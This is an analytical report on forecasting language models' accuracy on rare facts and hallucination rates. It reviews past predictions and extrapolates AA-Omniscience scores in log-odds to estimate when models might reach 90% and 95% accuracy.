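Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant training documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of model size. A straight line fitted very well (R² = 0.98). Extrapolated, it reaches the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained for the task, at over 10^18 parameters, about six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, 10^15, possibly because fits to other models and question sets gave different estimates.

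The projection assumes that the line stays straight. The BLOOM models span about 2.5 orders of magnitude in size, and the projection extends the line by almost seven more. It also assumes that only size changes, with the same training text, number of passes through it and training method as BLOOM.

A later projection shows how much the first assumption matters. Smith and colleagues used their S-shaped formula to estimate how many parameters a model would need to reach a quality of 0.90 on their rarest topic, preventing school dropout in rural areas. They report about 50 trillion, although their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 20,000 times smaller than 10^18.

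The two studies tested different things, but the choice of curve alone could produce a gap of this size. For the school dropout topic, the S-shaped formula gives a quality of 0.01 at the size of the smallest BLOOM model and 0.24 at the size of the largest. A straight line through those two points, with model size on a logarithmic scale, reaches 0.90 at about 3 × 10^18 parameters. This estimate is too high because the line is fitted to the early part of the S-curve and misses the steep rise that follows. The BLOOM results were closer to a straight line than this example, but a good fit over 2.5 orders of magnitude can't rule out a gentler bend.

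The 2022 projection remains untested because nobody has built a model anywhere near that size. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has roughly 4.7 trillion parameters, 27 times as many as the largest BLOOM model, with a wide margin of error. Yet the accuracy of OpenAI's models on the sixth tier of Li's probes rose from 26% to 67% in about three years. The projection used different questions, so the results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that progress on quite rare facts didn't require a model of the projected size.

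The second assumption held up less well, because developers changed how they train models. With Meta's rewriting method, a small model learned many more rare facts without being made larger. Kandpal and colleagues had themselves suggested making more passes over less text, or using a training objective that puts more weight on important facts. They also thought retrieval was more promising than making models larger, and that judgment has held up best.

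### Public forecasts about hallucination

In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would get hallucination to "a much, much better place". He expected this to take "a year and a half, two years", and added that "at that point we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2023). When the two years ended in June 2025, OpenAI's newest reasoning models were o3 and o4-mini, which gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA than o1 had. Two months later GPT-5 did much better on typical prompts, so the first part of the forecast was only slightly late.

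The last part was wrong. In May 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025) cited reports that hallucinations were "becoming more frequent". A year later, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) said AI tools "might be hallucinating less" but warned that their remaining errors were convincing.

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz in *AI gets accurate*, the scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this prediction, then complained that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to allow a model that "still goofs 20% of the time".

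A bet on a 20% error rate would also have needed to specify the test and whether the rate was a share of questions or of claims. In 2025, GPT-5 with thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of SimpleQA questions, well above that threshold. Claude Opus 4 was below it on SimpleQA Verified, with wrong answers to 16% of questions, but only because it declined to answer nearly two thirds of them. On ordinary ChatGPT prompts with browsing, under 5% of GPT-5's claims were wrong.

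Other optimistic forecasts were too vague to score. Crovitz expected models to "begin to stop confabulating" in 2024, which almost any improvement would satisfy. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported a former Google researcher's view, which could be correct even if models still hallucinated a year later.

The sceptics' predictions were more accurate, partly because they were safer. In September 2023, Marcus said in GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* that GPT-5 "will continue to hallucinate. And the same with GPT-6". Both models do hallucinate, but a single false answer would have proved him right. His prediction also covered only models that were bigger and trained on more data, not models that also used thinking and newer post-training.

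The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien "This isn't fixable", a prediction that can't be proved wrong because it has no date. She also predicted, more specifically, that the remaining failures would be harder for readers to notice "because they are more obscure". This is the best of the 2023 forecasts, since leading models now answer nearly all of Li's easy questions correctly but still miss most of the hardest ones.

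A play-money market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, gave a probability of 8% in November 2025. Its creator had promised to resolve it as yes if hallucinations "have been solved", but specified no test or threshold. That estimate was sensible, but we can infer little from it about how much error the traders expected.

The most quantitative forecast is in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* (February 2025), by the usability expert Jakob Nielsen. He fitted a line to the hallucination rates of 72 models on a public leaderboard and found a drop of 3 percentage points a year, which would bring the rate to zero in February 2027. A second line, fitted to 62 models with estimated sizes, fell 3 points for each tenfold increase in size and reached zero at about 10 trillion parameters. Nielsen warned that a regression line is not a true predictor, and he didn't expect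 errors to disappear entirely, because the last cases are always the hardest.

Nielsen's deadline is still two months away, but a straight line doesn't suit a rate that can't go below zero. The line implies a rate of about 6% in February 2025 and 3% a year later. Repeating that first-year improvement in log-odds gives about 1.5% in February 2027 and never reaches zero. The leaderboard also tests whether a model can summarize a supplied document without adding anything the document doesn't support, which is much easier than recalling rare facts.

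Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in other areas of AI, as Benjamin Todd found for the 18 months to September 2026. But executives expected hallucination to decline faster than it did, perhaps because they saw errors on common questions disappearing and assumed the remaining errors would disappear as quickly.

### How each cause behaves over time

**Model size** gives the most regular trend. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points on Li's probes. Under Smith and colleagues' formula, keeping quality the same on a topic ten times rarer takes about twice the parameters. Models can grow only as far as companies and customers will pay for them. Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis (2026) suggests that Fable 5 may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Projecting accuracy from size therefore also requires predicting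 budgets and chip prices.

**Exposure in training** used to change slowly, because new collections of text mostly cover the same subjects as old ones. Developers can now increase it at will by rewriting text, so progress can come in a single jump when a company decides to pay for the extra training. The nearly flat trend that Li found among open models of a given size reflects what developers have chosen to do so far, so it can't be reliably extended to 2030.

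Thinking can help a model recall only facts it has stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the WikiProfile facts and failed to recall 11% even with thinking, so better recall could add at most about 11 points on that test. The limit on accuracy is lower for much rarer facts and rises as models store more, so gains from thinking are a poor trend to project on their own.

Abstention can rise or fall from one release to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%, far below its predecessor's. A few months later, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, and its rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate also rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1 because the newer model attempted more questions.

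Leaderboards may now give developers a reason to make models decline more questions. Artificial Analysis says that AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% of its overall Intelligence Index and that the hallucination rate, reversed so that a lower rate scores higher, counts for 5%. A model with Fable 5.2's results gives 79 right answers and about 12 wrong ones per 100 questions. Turning one wrong answer into a right one would add about 0.21 points to its index score, while declining that question would add 0.24. A developer could therefore raise the score with less effort by making the model decline more often than by teaching it more facts.

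Retrieval can find only what somebody has written down and a search engine has indexed. On SimpleQA, accuracy with retrieval is already close to the maximum. For a birth year that appears only in one gallery's catalog, progress depends partly on whether somebody puts the catalog online, which we can't predict from trends in AI.

### A projection from AA-Omniscience

Accuracy on AA-Omniscience is the most tempting series to extend because it is recent, closed-book and rising fast. Extending it can test how much such a projection depends on the choices made in producing it. Log-odds are the right scale, since a straight line in percentages would soon pass 100%.

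The best accuracy was 39% when the test launched on November 16, 2025, and 67.2% for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The log-odds of 39% are ln(39/61) = −0.45, and those of 67.2% are ln(67.2/32.8) = 0.72.
2. The difference is 1.16. Over 0.79 years, that is a rise of 1.47 a year.
3. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94, which is 2.23 above Fable 5.1.
4. At 1.47 a year, closing that distance takes about a year and a half, so accuracy reaches 95% in March 2028.

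The table repeats this with other starting points, and once with a score from version 1.1 of the test:

| Start | End | Rise in log-odds per year | Reaches 90% | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 39%, November 2025 | Fable 5.1, 67.2%, September 2026 | 1.47 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 56%, November 2025 | Fable 5.1, 67.2%, September 2026 | 0.61 | February 2029 | May 2030 |
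| Fable 5, 65.4%, June 2026 | Fable 5.1, 67.2%, September 2026 | 0.35 | November 2030 | January 2033 |
| GPT-5, 39%, November 2025 | Fable 5.2, 79% on version 1.1, November 2026 | 1.81 | May 2027 | October 2027 |

The projected date for reaching 95% ranges from October 2027 to January 2033. The first two rows start within days of each other, but their projected dates differ by more than two years because Gemini 3 Pro came out just after the launch and raised the best score by 17 points. Including that jump treats it as typical of a year's progress, while leaving it out assumes that nothing similar will happen again.

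The third row is the weakest basis for extrapolation. Other models' scores have changed by at least as much as its 1.8-point rise without a new release. Fable 5's net score was 40 in the launch article and 43 in a later copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the questions in the Fable 5 test. If it was 15 points less accurate than Fable 5 on those questions (an invented figure), the fallback lowered the score by about 1.4 points, so a change in how often it occurs could explain most of the rise.

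The fourth row combines two different sets of questions, so its slope is not a valid measurement. The real slope may be steeper, because version 1.1 is harder for most models. A proper projection for version 1.1 needs scores on that version from at least two leading models released well apart.

Smaller choices also shift the projected dates. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, three months before the test. Counting from its release moves the 95% date in the first row from March to September 2028. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, as on SimpleQA, the highest possible score is 97%, and the original March date moves to August 2028.

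Despite these problems, the series still has some use for short forecasts. If Fable 5.2 would score about 79% on the old questions, extrapolating the slopes in the first two rows gives a score of 90% on those questions between June 2027 and April 2028. That range seems reasonable for questions of this kind, but it isn't a forecast for rare facts, because the test selects questions for expertise, not rarity.

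### Whether size alone explains the rise

Knowing what caused the rise in accuracy can help predict whether it will continue. If model size were the only cause, further gains would depend on how much larger models can get.

Li's slope for all 93 open models is 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, and fits to dense or mixture-of-experts models alone give 14.5 to 15.1. If that slope applied to AA-Omniscience, the 28-point rise from GPT-5 to Fable 5.1 would require a model about 60 to 90 times larger. The 40-point rise from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, ignoring the change of version, would require one about 330 to 570 times larger. Li's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 2 trillion parameters, so Fable 5.2 would have around a quadrillion, too many for any company to run at anything like current prices.

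But Li's slope may not apply to AA-Omniscience, because it is an average over seven difficulty tiers, and size makes little difference in the easiest and hardest ones. In the fourth tier, where size matters most, the slope is 30 points. If most AA-Omniscience questions are about that hard for today's models, gaining 28 points would take a ninefold increase in model size, and gaining 40 points would take about a 22-fold increase. The best slope to use would be the one for AA-Omniscience itself, where Artificial Analysis describes a strong relationship between accuracy and size among open models.

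Two comparisons suggest that other causes contributed a lot. On Li's probes, Fable 5 scored 80.5% and GPT-5 with thinking scored 76.5%, a difference that corresponds to less than a doubling in size. On AA-Omniscience, the same two models were about 25 points apart. Refusals may have lowered Fable 5's score on the probes, or Anthropic may have trained it on far more text about law, medicine and software than about the founding dates of small towns. Customers pay for help with those three subjects, and AA-Omniscience tests them.

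The second comparison is between two Google models. Jackson and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, which is cheaper and presumably smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, reached 54% in early 2026, just behind Pro's 56%. If size were the main cause, the gap should have been larger.

Thinking could explain part of the rise, since it added 15 points for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5 already used thinking when it scored 39%, so adding thinking can't explain the whole rise, although later models may think in ways that help recall more. More guessing explains very little. GPT-5 attempted about 88% of questions and Fable 5.1 attempted 93%, so if a quarter of the extra guesses were right, they added about one point.

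The 28-point rise most plausibly came from a mix of larger models, better training text and better recall. A fivefold increase in size, for example, would add 11 points at Li's average slope and 21 at the slope for the fourth tier, and better training text and recall could easily account for the rest. Developers can repeat some of those improvements more cheaply than they can increase size fivefold again, so accuracy could keep rising for a while even if models stop growing.

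### Why there is no date for closing the tail

The long tail of facts has no fixed end, so there is no fixed point at which models will know all of it. Some streams, for example, are missing from Wikidata and appear only on a local map. New villages, films and scientists also keep entering the record with one or two mentions each, as the theory of facts seen once predicts, so a model that knew everything in today's tail would still have new facts to learn next year.

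A forecast therefore has to specify which facts it covers. GPT-5.5 gets 96% of Li's fourth tier right and 67% of the sixth, while no model gets much more than a quarter of the seventh, so how much the leading models can still improve depends on the tier. The forecast also has to specify its measure, because a model can halve its wrong answers by declining to answer more often, without learning anything. Finally, it has to specify whether the model is allowed to search, which made a 40-point difference for GPT-5 on SimpleQA.

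Here are three questions that meet these conditions:

- **Specialist facts from memory.** Will any model score at least 90% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience version 1.1 by December 31, 2027? If Artificial Analysis replaces that version earlier, its last published scores decide. From 79%, this needs a rise in log-odds of 0.76 a year, which lies between the 0.61 and 1.47 in the first two rows of the projection table. It is somewhat more likely than not.
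- **Rare facts in small models.** Will an open model with at most 10 billion parameters, released by the end of 2027, correctly answer half of a fresh set of questions built to the rules of Li's fourth tier, without search or thinking? Llama 3.1 8B got 26% on the original set. The slow trend at a fixed size points to no. A yes would be good evidence that developers had started to train small models on rare facts.
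- **Obscure research with search.** Will a model with web search get below 15% on HalluHard's research questions by the end of 2027, using the original grading software? Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 29.6%. A threshold much lower than 15% would be risky, because the software and human checkers disagreed on 12% of judgments about whether a source supported a claim, so grading errors could decide the result.
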